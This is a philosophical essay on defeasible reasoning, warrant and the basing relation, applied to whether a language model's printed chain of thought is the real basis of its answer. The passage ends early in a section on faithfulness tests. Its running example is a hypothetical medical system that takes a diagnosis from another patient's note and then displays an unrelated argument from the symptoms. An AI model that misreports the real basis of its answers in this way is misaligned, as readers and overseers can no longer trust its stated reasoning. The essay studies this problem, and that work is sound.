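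The argument concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". A theorem is a sentence that can be proved from no premises. A program can list the theorems by generating possible proofs one by one, checking each, and writing down the last line of each correct one. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, and nothing else does. Sets that a mechanical procedure can list in this way are called recursively enumerable.

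The non-theorems are not recursively enumerable. If a program could list them, we could run it alongside the program that lists the theorems and wait for any given sentence to appear on one list or the other. That would be a mechanical test for whether a sentence is a theorem, and Church's theorem rules out any such test. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that a sentence is a non-theorem, since its shortest proof may be longer than any the program has tried.

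Suppose a reasoner infers P defeasibly. If not-P is a theorem, P is unwarranted, because there is an argument against it that needs no premises and cannot be defeated. A reasoner that waits to confirm that not-P is not a theorem before believing P may wait forever, even when P is warranted.

No cleverer procedure could confirm warrant in every case by some other route. If a reliable friend asserts P, and the reasoner has no other information that bears on P, then P is warranted exactly when not-P isn't a theorem. A procedure that could confirm warrant in such cases for every P would therefore give us a way to list the non-theorems, which is impossible.

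That leaves a designer with an unpleasant choice. A reasoner that waits for certainty will never affirm many warranted conclusions, and a reasoner that doesn't wait will sometimes affirm unwarranted ones. According to Pollock, every automated defeasible reasoner except his own OSCAR avoided the choice by working in a very weak language, usually one with no way of expressing "every" and "some". In such languages a program can test whether any sentence is a theorem, but there isn't much that anyone can say in them. (Pollock was describing his competitors, and one might want a second opinion.)

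The result excludes a general method, but it may still be possible to tell whether a particular conclusion is warranted. We could work out the status of B in the medical case because there are only a handful of premises and we stipulated that nothing else bears on it. Nobody can stipulate that for a real chart and everything a doctor knows or a model has learned about medicine. There will usually be no point at which someone can say that all the relevant inferences have been drawn.

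### Reasoning without a guarantee

Pollock responds by giving up the guarantee. A reasoner should draw conclusions from the reasoning it has done, act on them when it has to act, and withdraw them if it later finds a defeater. *The Theoretical Basis* compares these conclusions to defendants who are "innocent until proven guilty". Acting on such a conclusion is reasonable even though nobody can prove that it will never have to be withdrawn.

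This needs some standard for how well the reasoner does, or any sequence of guesses and retractions would pass. Pollock's standard is what he calls a defeasible enumeration of the warranted propositions. Let Jₙ be the set of propositions that are justified at stage n of the reasoning. For every proposition p that the reasoner is interested in:

- if p is warranted, there is some stage N such that p is in Jₙ for every n ≥ N;
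- if p is unwarranted, there is some stage N such that p is not in Jₙ for any n ≥ N.

An ordinary enumeration never removes an item it has listed, but a defeasible enumeration may remove and restore p repeatedly, as long as it eventually settles on the right verdict.

The friend's assertion shows why this is possible when an ordinary enumeration isn't. The reasoner believes P straight away and starts looking for a proof of not-P. It gives up P for good if it finds one, and otherwise keeps P forever. Either way it changes its mind at most once and ends with the right verdict, so it meets both conditions without solving the problem Church showed to be unsolvable. But it can't always tell when it has finished. After a million steps without a proof, its belief in P may be final, or it may be one step from a retraction. Pollock's *How to reason defeasibly* (1992) describes a reasoner that takes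 this general approach and handles first-order logic without working like an ordinary theorem prover.

A reasoner that aims at this standard can't stop reasoning from a conclusion as soon as it finds a defeater for it. *The Theoretical Basis* calls that policy a natural first thought but says it cannot work. Suppose two long arguments each end in a defeater for an early step of the other. If their reasons are equally strong, both should be defeated. But if the reasoner finishes one first, it will mark the early step of the other as defeated and never work out the rest. The first argument then survives only because the reasoner stopped before reaching the defeater for it.

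A conclusion's status as justified or unjustified may never settle. For example, a file might begin with Jones's report that it is raining. The second entry calls Jones unreliable, the third calls the second unreliable, and so on without end. A reasoner who takes in one entry at a time will be justified in believing that it is raining, then not justified, then justified again, forever, even though all the entries were there from the start.

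The proposition still has a definite status on the idealised graph, which has two status assignments. Jones's report and every second entry after it supply undefeated arguments on one assignment, and the entries in between do on the other. "It is raining" is undefeated on only one of them, so it is defeated and therefore unwarranted. The reasoner ought eventually to settle on "not justified", but it never settles, so it fails Pollock's standard for this proposition. It would do worse if it took in two new entries at each stage instead of one, because "It is raining" would then be justified at every stage and the reasoner would settle on the wrong verdict. "Justification in the limit" is a convenient description of warrant, but the stages of actual reasoning need not converge on it.

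(Plantinga's *Appendix* on Pollock describes an alternation that is easy to confuse with this one. Pollock's older rule computed defeat level by level, and under it some arguments are undefeated at every even level and defeated at every odd one. Those levels are steps in a calculation on one fixed graph, during which the reasoner learns and infers nothing. An argument that alternates in this way does not count as ultimately undefeated.)

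### Would the ideal reasoner's agreement be enough?

Someone might argue that the displayed argument justifies the system's answer however the system reached it, even if it got B from somebody else's note. Their reason would be that on the dated chart, the system's prompt contained enough to support B, and an ideal reasoner with that prompt would have answered "B".

People treat one another's work in much this way. A mathematician who guesses a theorem and proves it a year later publishes only the proof, and nobody thinks worse of the theorem. Replacing the steps that actually led to a result with a sound argument is called rational reconstruction. With a language model, this approach has the further advantage that nobody has to find out what happened inside the network. It also prevents the system from benefiting from having ignored the drug. Pollock lends some support by describing the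 warranted propositions as the target of defeasible reasoning.

The problem with this defence is that it doesn't depend on the displayed reasoning. If an ideal reasoner would conclude B from the prompt, that was true before the system printed anything, and it would be true whatever the system printed. Fermat's last theorem, for example, was warranted for anyone who accepted the axioms behind Wiles's proof, centuries before he found it. If an ideal reasoner's agreement were enough, a page of bad algebra ending in Fermat's claim would have justified the claim in 1900.

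The ideal reasoner may also accept the answer but reject the displayed argument. In the earlier version where 85% of patients with the symptoms who take the drug have B, B is warranted only because of the new argument that takes the drug into account. The displayed argument, which uses the symptoms alone, is defeated outright on the idealised graph. A defender who says "the ideal reasoner would have agreed" is relying on an argument that the system didn't give.

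The account could also require the ideal reasoner to accept the displayed argument as well as the answer, so that the argument must be undefeated on the idealised graph. This is an improvement, since it excludes the bad algebra and the 85% case and makes what the system displays matter. It is also a reasonable account of when an argument supports an answer, given everything in the prompt, but whether the system is justified in giving the answer is a separate question. In the bottom left cell of the table, the argument from the symptoms is undefeated on the idealised graph because the dates rule out the drug. The system has considered the drug but not the dates, so it has an objection to its own conclusion that it hasn't answered, even though an ideal reasoner could.

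The amendment doesn't help a reader much either. Someone who has only the printed paragraph can't tell which column of the table applies, because the dates are in the chart. Even a reader with the whole prompt would have to consider what else follows from it. Finding one defeater wouldn't settle the question, since a further inference may defeat it, and neither would finding none. A machine-checked proof is different, because no further inference can undercut its steps. A specialist who works through the chart can have good reason to think that B is warranted, but that reason comes from working through the chart, and the displayed argument has at most suggested where to start.

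Pollock's own views fit this defence poorly anyway. In *Epistemology* he says he wants to know how he should reason, given his limited memory and time, and not how a "mythical ideal agent" should. People often claim that an ideal agent would believe every logical consequence of its beliefs. We can't do that, and Pollock concludes that we shouldn't. In *Cognitive Carpentry* (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*), he writes that a theory of rationality can be correct only if somebody could implement it. Nobody could implement a theory that required reasoners to believe all and only what is warranted. So warrant can be the goal of reasoning, but not the condition for being justified now.

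### Whose information?

The claim that an ideal reasoner would accept B is incomplete until we say what information the reasoner starts from. This is fairly clear for a person, at least in principle, because perceptual input supplies the initial nodes, but it isn't clear for a language model.

Pollock opens *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* by distinguishing two kinds of defeasible reasoner. One is a tool whose human operator supplies the premises, including the background knowledge. The other is a model of an intelligent agent, which has to acquire its own premises through something like sensors. A language model is a bit of both, since the user supplies the chart but the model got its medical knowledge from training.

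In the medical case, an ideal reasoner given only the prompt could conclude very little. The prompt gives the drug's name but not its effects, so nothing in it connects the drug with the symptoms. It also doesn't give how often the symptoms occur with B, so it gives no basis for the argument for B. We have to add background knowledge, and the verdict depends on how much we add. Suppose that the training data included one obscure case report of the drug causing these symptoms. It is unclear whether that report is part of the model's starting information, because training doesn't leave behind a list of premises, and a model may produce a fact under one wording of a question but not under another. If we count whatever the model could produce under some wording, B may be unwarranted because of a report that would never have affected any answer the model actually gave. If we count only what it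 produces readily, different conclusions may be warranted for two models given the same prompt.

The reader starts from different information again. A doctor who examined the patient this morning knows things that aren't in the chart, so B can be warranted by the model's information but not by the doctor's. What the doctor should believe when choosing a treatment depends on the doctor's own information. Learning that an ideal reasoner would have concluded B from the prompt is useful, but the doctor still has to consider the morning's examination.

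*The Theoretical Basis* defines warrant relative to a stock of reasons and inference rules as well as a set of premises. Suppose a system has learned to treat any diagnosis in a file as a reason to believe that the current patient has it, and has no rule for undercutting that inference when the diagnosis concerns someone else. If we idealised from that system's reasons and rules, the wrong patient's note would warrant B, which is absurd.

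Pollock can avoid this problem because he holds that a concept's role in reasoning makes it the concept it is, so people who reason by different norms have different concepts. On this view, the system with the strange rule means something different by "B" than the doctor does, so it isn't reasoning badly about whether the patient has B. *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism* objects with the case of Paul, whose brain lesion makes him believe that something orange is appearing to him whenever he has the kind of experience that church bells normally produce. Paul conforms to his own norms, but even if his belief happens to be true, he doesn't come close to knowing it. It seems better to judge a displayed argument by the rules a competent reader would accept, and to admit that this is a choice, because a standard of warrant based on the system's own rules becomes more generous the worse the system reasons.

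### Warranted and wrong

Warrant doesn't guarantee truth. B is warranted on the dated chart, but one in ten patients with these symptoms doesn't have B, so this patient may not. The patient may still have B if the chart is undated and B is unwarranted. And since the initial nodes are taken as given even in the idealised graph, B can be warranted because of a clerical error.

Accuracy on a benchmark, the share of a set of questions with known answers that a model gets right, doesn't measure warrant. Suppose 90 of 100 patients with dated charts have B. A system that works through each chart and answers "B" every time gets 90 right, and all 100 answers are warranted, including the 10 wrong ones. If the charts are undated and only half of 100 patients have B, a system that answers "B" every time gets 50 right, and none of its answers is warranted. Another system might get 60 of these patients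 right through lucky guesses, but its answers would be no more warranted.

Accuracy can also be high for reasons unrelated to the displayed arguments. Suppose nearly every note in a test set is in the right patient's file. A system that copies the diagnosis from the note and then prints an argument from the symptoms will score about as well as the colleagues who wrote the notes. Its score won't distinguish it from a system that reaches equally accurate diagnoses by reasoning from the symptoms.

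If a system has been right in 90% of cases like this one, its track record still gives a reader a defeasible reason to believe its next answer, by the statistical syllogism. But this is a new argument, with the track record as its premise, and it would be just as strong if the system displayed no reasoning. It is also open to the same kind of defeater as the argument from the symptoms. If the system does worse on files that contain a stray note, and the reader learns that this file contains one, the overall track record no longer supports the answer.

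Unlike warrant, Pollock's objective justification has to survive every further truth. If the patient doesn't have B, that is one of those truths, and the argument for B fails. Objective justification also requires the reasoner to *instantiate* the argument, which warrant does not. Plantinga's *Appendix* explains that this means being in the states the argument starts from and believing its conclusion on the basis of that argument. A system that answers "B" because of the note could display an argument from the symptoms that survives every truth about the patient, without basing its answer on that argument.

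## What makes a reason the reason a conclusion is held

At one minute past ten, the system in the medical case has an undefeated argument for B, but it may still be answering "B" because of the wrong patient's note. People can be in the same position. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors who both followed the evidence closely throughout Mansour's trial. Miss Knowit believes that he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Mansour is guilty, so both jurors are right, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is.

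Both jurors have propositional justification, which means they have good reasons for the claim, whether or not they believe it for those reasons. Only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, meaning she believes the claim in a justified way. Demircioglu (2019), in *The priority of propositional justification*, traces the distinction to a 1978 paper by Roderick Firth. On the usual account, Miss Not lacks doxastic justification because her belief isn't based on the evidence. The basing relation holds between a belief and the reasons for which somebody holds it, and is narrower than explanation in general. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, give the example of Jane, who makes coffee every morning. The fact that caffeine is mildly addictive may help explain this, but Jane's own reason is that coffee wakes her up.

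Pollock's definition of justification leaves basing out, though he did think basing matters. In a passage Turri quotes, Pollock and Joseph Cruz write that having a good reason to believe something isn't enough to be justified in believing it, because one must also believe it on the basis of that reason.

### Good reasons used badly

Turri thinks basing a belief on good reasons isn't enough either, because it also matters how one uses them. A carpenter can build a bad deck even with the finest tools and timber. Two more jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, both know that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both judge that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, but Miss Improper does so only because of a tea-leaf reading. Each infers from the four facts that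 Mansour is guilty, but only Miss Proper is justified.

Turri's next example contains no bad reasons, which avoids the possible reply that Miss Improper has just added a bad reason to her good ones. Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons, and both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses the ordinary rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Lacy uses a rule that leads from any two claims to any third. He relies only on excellent reasons, but nobody could get a justified belief by following that rule.

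Demircioglu replies that the usual account never allowed people to use their reasons however they liked. He distinguishes psychological basing, in which a reason somehow figures in forming the belief, from epistemic basing, in which the person also uses the reason properly. Lacy's basing is only psychological. The two philosophers mostly disagree about whether proper use is part of basing or a separate requirement, since both agree that a belief is not justified if the person uses the reason badly.

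The requirement makes it hard to judge reasoning from a display. If Ponens and Lacy wrote out their arguments, they would write the same three lines. In the medical case, a system might get from the symptoms to B by picking the disease whose name most resembles the name of the main symptom. Its answer would depend on the symptoms, as the displayed argument suggests, but would still be unjustified.

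Turri draws a further conclusion, which is that propositional justification depends on ability. A claim is propositionally justified for someone, he proposes, because that person currently has some way of coming to believe it that would make the belief doxastically justified. Imagine two systems that have the dated chart and the same medical knowledge, neither of which has started to reason. Only one of them is capable of working out that the dates rule out the drug. B is warranted for both and, in Pollock's sense, justified for neither. If Turri is right, B is propositionally justified only for the capable one. (Demircioglu thinks that defenders of the usual account can accept this too.)

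### The superstitious lawyer

Most theories of basing are causal, meaning that a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes the belief in the right way. Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes it as follows.

Someone has committed eight murders. All the evidence points to a lawyer's client for seven of them, and everybody assumes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, consults them and comes to believe that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a very complicated argument that shows his client to be innocent of that murder. He follows the argument and recognises that it works. But the crimes are so horrible that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that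 the killer of all eight victims has been found, and only his faith in the cards, not the argument, can overcome that desire.

Lehrer concludes that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge. Knowledge requires basing the belief on a good reason, and the cards are a terrible one, so the lawyer's belief must be based on the argument. The argument doesn't cause the belief, so a belief can be based on a reason that doesn't cause it.

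Alvin Goldman rejects the verdict. When he clearly imagines the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows", or that the lawyer's belief is justified. Bondy and Carter hold that the belief is justified and properly based but falls short of knowledge for other reasons.

People may disagree about the case partly because it is hard to imagine consistently. The lawyer recognises that the argument shows his client is innocent, yet the argument can't make him believe it. Readers who focus on the recognition may be picturing a man who accepts the argument, while those who focus on the cards may be picturing a man who follows it without accepting it.

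A machine in this position is easy to imagine. Suppose that developers have trained the medical system to avoid naming frightening diseases, and that B is one. The system works through the dated chart and writes a sound argument for B, but without the note, its training would still have made it answer "drug reaction". Adding the note is enough to change its answer to "B".

### Causes, and chains that go wrong

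On Paul Moser's account of inferential knowledge, which the Stanford entry gives as an example of a causal account, a belief rests on a reason when believing the reason and associating it with the belief together keep the belief in place. The entry compares this to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. To associate the two, the person must have been directly aware, though not necessarily in words, that the reason supports the belief, and must be disposed to turn to that reason when attending only to the evidence. The lawyer can meet the association requirement, but his belief doesn't rest on the argument because the argument isn't keeping it in place.

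Moser adds that the reason must sustain the belief in a "nondeviant" way. Deviant causal chains are the standard difficulty for causal theories. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is no part of his reason for that belief. A causal theory has to exclude such chains, preferably with a condition more informative than "the chain must be of the sort that makes the cause a reason".

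Kevin McCain tries to do so with an account of causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way, once we set aside any redundant causes of Y. X is a direct cause if changing it would change Y even with every other causally relevant event set aside. A person's belief that p is then based on a set of reasons R at a given time if and only if, at that time:

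1. each reason in R is a direct cause of the person's believing p;
2. each reason in R is an actual cause of the person's believing p;
3. if someone switched off all the other direct causes of the belief and left every reason in R as it is, the person would still believe p.

Seeing Sylvia fails condition 1, because the pain comes between it and the belief. The lawyer's argument fails condition 2, because it isn't an actual cause of his belief, and condition 3, because he would stop believing in his client's innocence if someone removed his faith in the cards.

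Condition 3 is also useful when a belief has more causes than it needs. Suppose the note and the symptoms would each have been enough to make the system answer "B". Deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so someone who deleted one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. The symptoms pass McCain's condition because the system still answers "B" with only the note switched off, and the note passes in the same way. The answer then rests on a good reason and a bad one. The bad one seems fairly harmless here because the symptoms would have produced the same answer without it, whereas Miss Improper's evidence counted for her only because of the tea leaves.

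A drawback of McCain's solution is that basing no longer passes along a chain of inferences. Suppose Sally believes p and "if p then q", infers q, and then uses "if q then t" to infer t. On McCain's account, her belief in t depends on p but isn't based on it, because p is not a direct cause. In a forty-step chain of thought, the answer might then be based on only the last line or two, which is an odd result if we want to know the system's reasons. We could still use McCain's conditions to check whether each step is based on the steps it is supposed to follow from.

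Other philosophers exclude deviant chains by adding a condition on how the reason causes the belief. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief *because* the person believes that the reason supports it. Turri requires that the causation manifest the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. Both proposals exclude Sylvia's case. Both also lead to Goldman's conclusion about the lawyer, because both require that the argument cause his belief.

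### What would have caused it

Marshall Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping a causal account of reasons. His solution is to let a reason count even if it didn't cause the belief, as long as it would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the reason and the belief had both still been present. He calls such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant.

To apply this to the lawyer, we remove the cards but keep both the argument and his belief that his client is innocent. He could hold that belief only without his strong desire to see his client as the killer of all eight, because the desire would have blocked it. Without the desire, nothing would stop the argument from convincing him, so the argument would have caused the belief. On Swain's account, the belief therefore rests on the argument.

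The result of Swain's test depends almost entirely on holding the belief fixed. Without the cards, the lawyer would have believed that his client was guilty. Similarly, without the note, the medical system that avoids frightening diseases would answer "drug reaction". Under Swain's test, we imagine that it answers "B" anyway, and then credit the displayed argument. That seems much too generous, especially to rationalisers, because if we remove whatever steers them but keep their conclusion, the argument they offer will often be the only thing left that could have led to it.

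Joseph Tolliver objects that the test can get the direction of reasoning wrong. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period from the length, so her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length. But she also knows how to calculate length from period. If we remove the measurement and keep both beliefs, she would have inferred the length from the period, so Swain has to count her belief about the period among her reasons for believing the length. Defenders of Swain can try to rule out this extra inference. Displayed reasoning similarly runs in the wrong direction when a system settles on B first and then describes the symptoms as "classic signs of B", because the description looks like a premise but the system got it from the conclusion.

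### Taking a reason to be a good one

Tolliver's own theory is doxastic, which here means that basing depends on what the person thinks about the reason. Someone bases a belief on a reason if they believe both, they believe that the reason is evidence for the belief, and learning the reason would raise their estimate of how likely the belief is to be true. (His exact version of the last condition is more complicated.) The last condition implies that the student's belief about the pendulum's length isn't based on its period, because working out the period from the length wouldn't make the student more confident about the length. The lawyer believes that his argument shows his client is innocent, so on this theory his belief in the client's innocence is based on the argument even though the argument doesn't cause that belief.

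Three cases are problems for this theory. Young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence. Adults may believe things for reasons they are unaware of. In the third case, Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. But this doesn't make his belief in God the reason he believes that it is raining.

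The Ezekiel case is the important one for language models because it is easy to get a model to write that its argument is an excellent reason for its answer. The model may write this only because the user asked for it. If so, the statement, like Ezekiel's opinion of his own beliefs, is weak evidence that the answer is held for that reason.

Keith Korcz combines the two approaches by counting a reason if it causes or sustains the belief in the right way, or if the person thinks it is a good reason for the belief. In the second case, the person's opinion must arise from both the reason and the belief. This rules out Ezekiel, whose opinion comes from Exidor, and lets in the lawyer, who formed his opinion by examining the argument. Critics call the combination ad hoc. Korcz replies that people take account of reasons both by being moved by them and by reflecting on them, and that it would be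 strange if the reflection never counted.

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, thinks most of this debate starts from the mistaken view that the facts about a person's reasons are settled before the person tries to justify the belief, so that the person can only discover and report them. Leite calls this view the Spectatorial Conception. It fits badly with what people do when asked why they believe something. They usually think about what can be said for the claim and don't investigate their own psychology. If someone answered, "To the best of my knowledge, my reasons are these," we would probably tell them to make up their mind.

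Leite concludes that people can settle what their reasons are by sincerely declaring them, much as they usually settle what they intend by declaring an intention. The declaration commits them to giving up the belief or finding better reasons if the stated ones turn out to be bad. If the declaration were only a hypothesis about their own psychology, they could reply that the belief probably rests on something else and may be fine.

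On Leite's account, people can't acquire good reasons merely by announcing them. The commitments must also help explain, in ordinary psychological terms, why the person believes the claim. Rationalisers can be sincere and still not make the reasons they offer their own, because those reasons don't explain the belief. Similarly, someone who believes something out of wishful thinking isn't justified just because they can state a good argument for it.

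This seems to lead to Goldman's verdict on the lawyer, because the lawyer endorses the argument but believes because of the cards. Leite still disagrees with causal theorists about whether the right cause is enough. If good reasons cause a belief, but the believer can offer only bad ones even when calm and given time, Leite holds that the good reasons merely affected the person.

### What started a belief and what keeps it going

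The reason that first produced a belief may differ from the reason that sustains it, just as the rope in Moser's example holds the plant up now, no matter who hung it there. Hardly anyone remembers how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. Goldman thinks people's original reasons can still justify such beliefs, even if they have forgotten those reasons. Others reply that these people have a present reason, which is that they feel sure and such feelings have usually been reliable.

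Reasons can also change while the belief stays the same. In an example from the Stanford entry, somebody infers that Pablo Neruda was a great poet from the premises that he was a revolutionary and that all great poets are revolutionaries. They later see that this doesn't follow, but by then they have learned that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and have come to believe that everyone who wins it is a great poet. They still accept both of the old premises and have never doubted that Neruda was a great poet, but they now believe it for a different reason.

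When post-hoc reasoning goes well, someone who reached a conclusion by other means can therefore come to hold it because of a good argument. Bondy and Carter quote Korcz on a person who holds a belief for bad reasons, has to defend it, discovers good reasons, and from then on believes it because of them. The belief becomes justified only at that point.

One sign that a person holds a conclusion because of an argument is that they would give up the conclusion if the argument failed. Leite lists this among the ways people show what their reasons are, along with refusing to argue backwards from the belief to the truth of the reasons. The lawyer does badly on the first test, which is the main one, because he would keep his belief even if his complicated argument turned out to be flawed.

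The test isn't a definition, because it can mislead in both directions. Someone with two good arguments, each of which is enough, may reasonably keep the belief when one of them fails. And someone who drops a belief at any objection at all will also drop it when the argument fails, which shows only that they are easily swayed. It helps to vary both the argument and its rival. For the system at one minute past ten, we would want to know:

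- whether it still answers "B" if the note stays but the chart turns out to have the dates wrong, so that the drug may explain the symptoms after all;
- whether it still answers "B" if the note goes and the argument stays.

If the model withdraws "B" in the case with the wrong dates but keeps it when only the note is removed, its answer now probably rests on the argument, even though the note first produced it. If it did the opposite, its answer would still rest on the note, as the lawyer's belief rests on the cards.

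### From beliefs to outputs

All of these theories are about beliefs, and it is controversial whether language models have any. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behaviour. This wasn't very useful for early models, but highly capable ones behave coherently enough for it to work well. The paper also concedes that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that the models believe anything. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a stricter proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, who want attributions of belief to meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, a model's supposed beliefs should tend to be true, fit together, hold up across different subjects, and affect what the model does, so a single statement such as "I believe it's B" wouldn't be enough.

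Whether models draw inferences is also controversial. According to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), a language model outputs the causes that typically go with given effects in its training data, rather than reasoning about causes. In the medical case, that would mean that the model outputs "B" because texts that list these symptoms tend to go on to mention B. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares how people and models predict causes and outcomes in everyday scenarios, and finds both strongly sensitive to what the scenario is about, which one wouldn't expect if they were applying an abstract model of the world. People seem to match patterns too, so if that ruled out reasoning, people wouldn't reason either.

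That is a fair reply to the sceptic, though it doesn't show that models do reason. The dispute may also matter less than it seems for the argument from symptoms. "Most patients with these symptoms have B" is itself a statement about what typically goes with what, and a learned association between the symptoms and B is similar. The two differ when there is a defeater. A reasoner who infers B defeasibly should become less willing to infer it after working out that the drug could explain the symptoms, whereas a bare association would stay the same.

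This suggests a standard for when a system has drawn an inference, which Pollock's definition needs and a model's printed text can't supply. A system has drawn an inference if its processing of the premises led it to the conclusion, and relevantly different premises would have led it to a different one. An unprinted inference can meet this standard. The student copying a proof from the board doesn't meet it, because he would have written the same last line whatever the premises were. Leite would probably find the standard too weak. He argues that creatures that can't endorse a reason or commit themselves to anything don't hold beliefs for reasons, even though they can do the kind of processing psychologists describe as reasoning.

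We can largely replace "belief" with "output" and leave the question of belief open. McCain's conditions still make sense if we write "answering B" where he has "believing p", and so does the requirement that the system use its reasons properly. The example of Jane's coffee is relevant here too. If a model answers "B" because B came first in a list of options, the order of the list explains the answer but isn't anything like a reason for it.

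Two differences remain. The first is that an answer is an event, while a belief lasts. Once the system has printed "B", nothing needs to sustain that answer, and it can't later come to rest on a better argument. But if somebody asked again, the argument from the symptoms would be part of the system's input, and its second "B" might rest on that argument even though its first did not. So when we ask what an answer rests on, we have to specify which answer we mean.

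People and models can both say something without taking it to be true, as a model may when it is told to name exactly one disease. Finding out what an output depends on tells us why the system gave it, but this may tell us less than finding out why Miss Knowit believes that Mansour is guilty.

### Two opposite verdicts on models

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, concludes that the outputs of language models "systematically lack proper basing relations". His evidence comes from two tasks in which a model explained what it thought was going on, chose an intervention, and saw the result. One was to make compiled programs run faster by choosing among 12 compiler instructions. The other was to improve the training of a neural network by adjusting 24 settings. He measured how often the intervention improved the result, and how often the model's stated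 hypothesis matched the changes in the measurements:

| Task | Intervention worked | Stated hypothesis matched |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up compiled programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a neural network's training | 60% | 90% |

With the compiler, the model often succeeded for reasons other than the ones it gave. In one case it predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor doesn't find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. With the neural network, the model was often right about the problem but wrong about how to fix it. It correctly attributed one bad result to a change of training method that had made the process unstable, but its fix raised the network's error from 0.77 to 1.17.

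Neither pattern shows that basing is missing. A ship's doctor who hands out lemons because he thinks acid cures scurvy is wrong about why lemons work, but that belief is still his reason for handing them out. A doctor who diagnoses an infection correctly may still prescribe the wrong antibiotic because of that diagnosis. Chacón Sartori compares what the model wrote with what happened in the computer, but basing is a relation between what the model wrote, or otherwise processed, and what it then did.

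Chacón Sartori has a more demanding notion in mind, on which correct actions must come from correct explanations, but "systematically" is still too strong. If both percentages count the same rounds, then in at least 31% of the compiler rounds the action worked although the explanation was wrong, so a correct explanation can't have produced those successes. But in at least 50% of the neural network rounds, the explanation was right and the action worked, since 60 and 90 add up to 150. The figures don't rule out that the model acted because of the explanation in those rounds. Chacón Sartori says that two tasks can establish only that such a mismatch is possible, not how common it is.

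He also reports that the model performed worse with more feedback, and takes this as further evidence that it doesn't base its outputs on the evidence it accumulates. But it might base them on that evidence and use it badly, just as Lacy would do worse with more premises.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite view. Choi argues that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer make sense if they were true, not a trace of the activity that produced it. A language model can supply such reasons, and when its training has been consistent with the subject, they will be correct in the way that any causal explanation is correct. Choi therefore rejects the complaint that models can't explain themselves because their explanations don't trace the activity inside the network, and notes that people don't explain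 their remarks by reporting what their neurons did either.

Choi is right that a list of activations would be useless as a justification. But Miss Not's real reason, that Mansour looks suspicious, is at the level of content rather than neurons, and so is the evidence she heard in court. If she recited that evidence when asked why she thought him guilty, it would make sense of her conclusion, but it would not be her reason for holding it. Similarly, the prompt in the medical case states both the note and the symptoms in plain English, and we can ask which of them led to "B" without asking about the network's internal activity in any detail.

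So reasons at the level of content can show whether an argument supports the answer, but not whether the system is justified in giving it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes roughly the right distinction when it gives plausible rationales "rationale-generation credit, but not decision-explanation credit". It also cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. As the paper argues, this is a good reason to be careful with human explanations, but no reason to be less careful with a model's.

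Leite thinks that offering reasons can make them one's own, but only if they really explain the belief. This could help Choi only if a model's displayed reasons meet that condition. They might, because a model's explanation becomes part of its input and so could come to determine its later answers, but printing the reasons doesn't guarantee it. If the system would still answer "B" when its argument no longer supported "B", the answer isn't based on the argument. Experiments that alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes can test this directly.

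## Do the written steps produce the answer?

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to test whether a written argument helped produce an answer. In an editing test, they change or delete part of the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In an early-answer test, they make the model answer before it has finished reasoning, or they predict its answer from its internal state at that point. With the medical system, they might change "most patients with these symptoms have B" to "few patients with these symptoms have B", or ask for a diagnosis before the system has written anything about symptoms.

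Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, credit Lanham and colleagues with introducing two tests in 2023, which were making a model answer before it finishes reasoning and removing steps from its reasoning. Editing the steps is an intervention of the kind McCain uses to define causation. An early answer lets us ask whether the model would have been as confident without its arguments, which is the question Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask about Dana.

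### Asking for the answer early

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, used early answers to compare eight models of between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The questions were multiple-choice and covered common sense, analytical reasoning and graduate-level science. For most of them, earlier work had found that a chain of thought helps little or not at all. After each written step, the researchers asked for an answer based on the reasoning so far, and recorded the probability of the answer that the model would eventually give:

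cᵢ = P(final answer, given the prompt and steps 1 to i)

c₀ is the model's confidence in its final answer before it writes any reasoning. If the written reasoning only justifies an answer the model already has, c should start high and stay flat.

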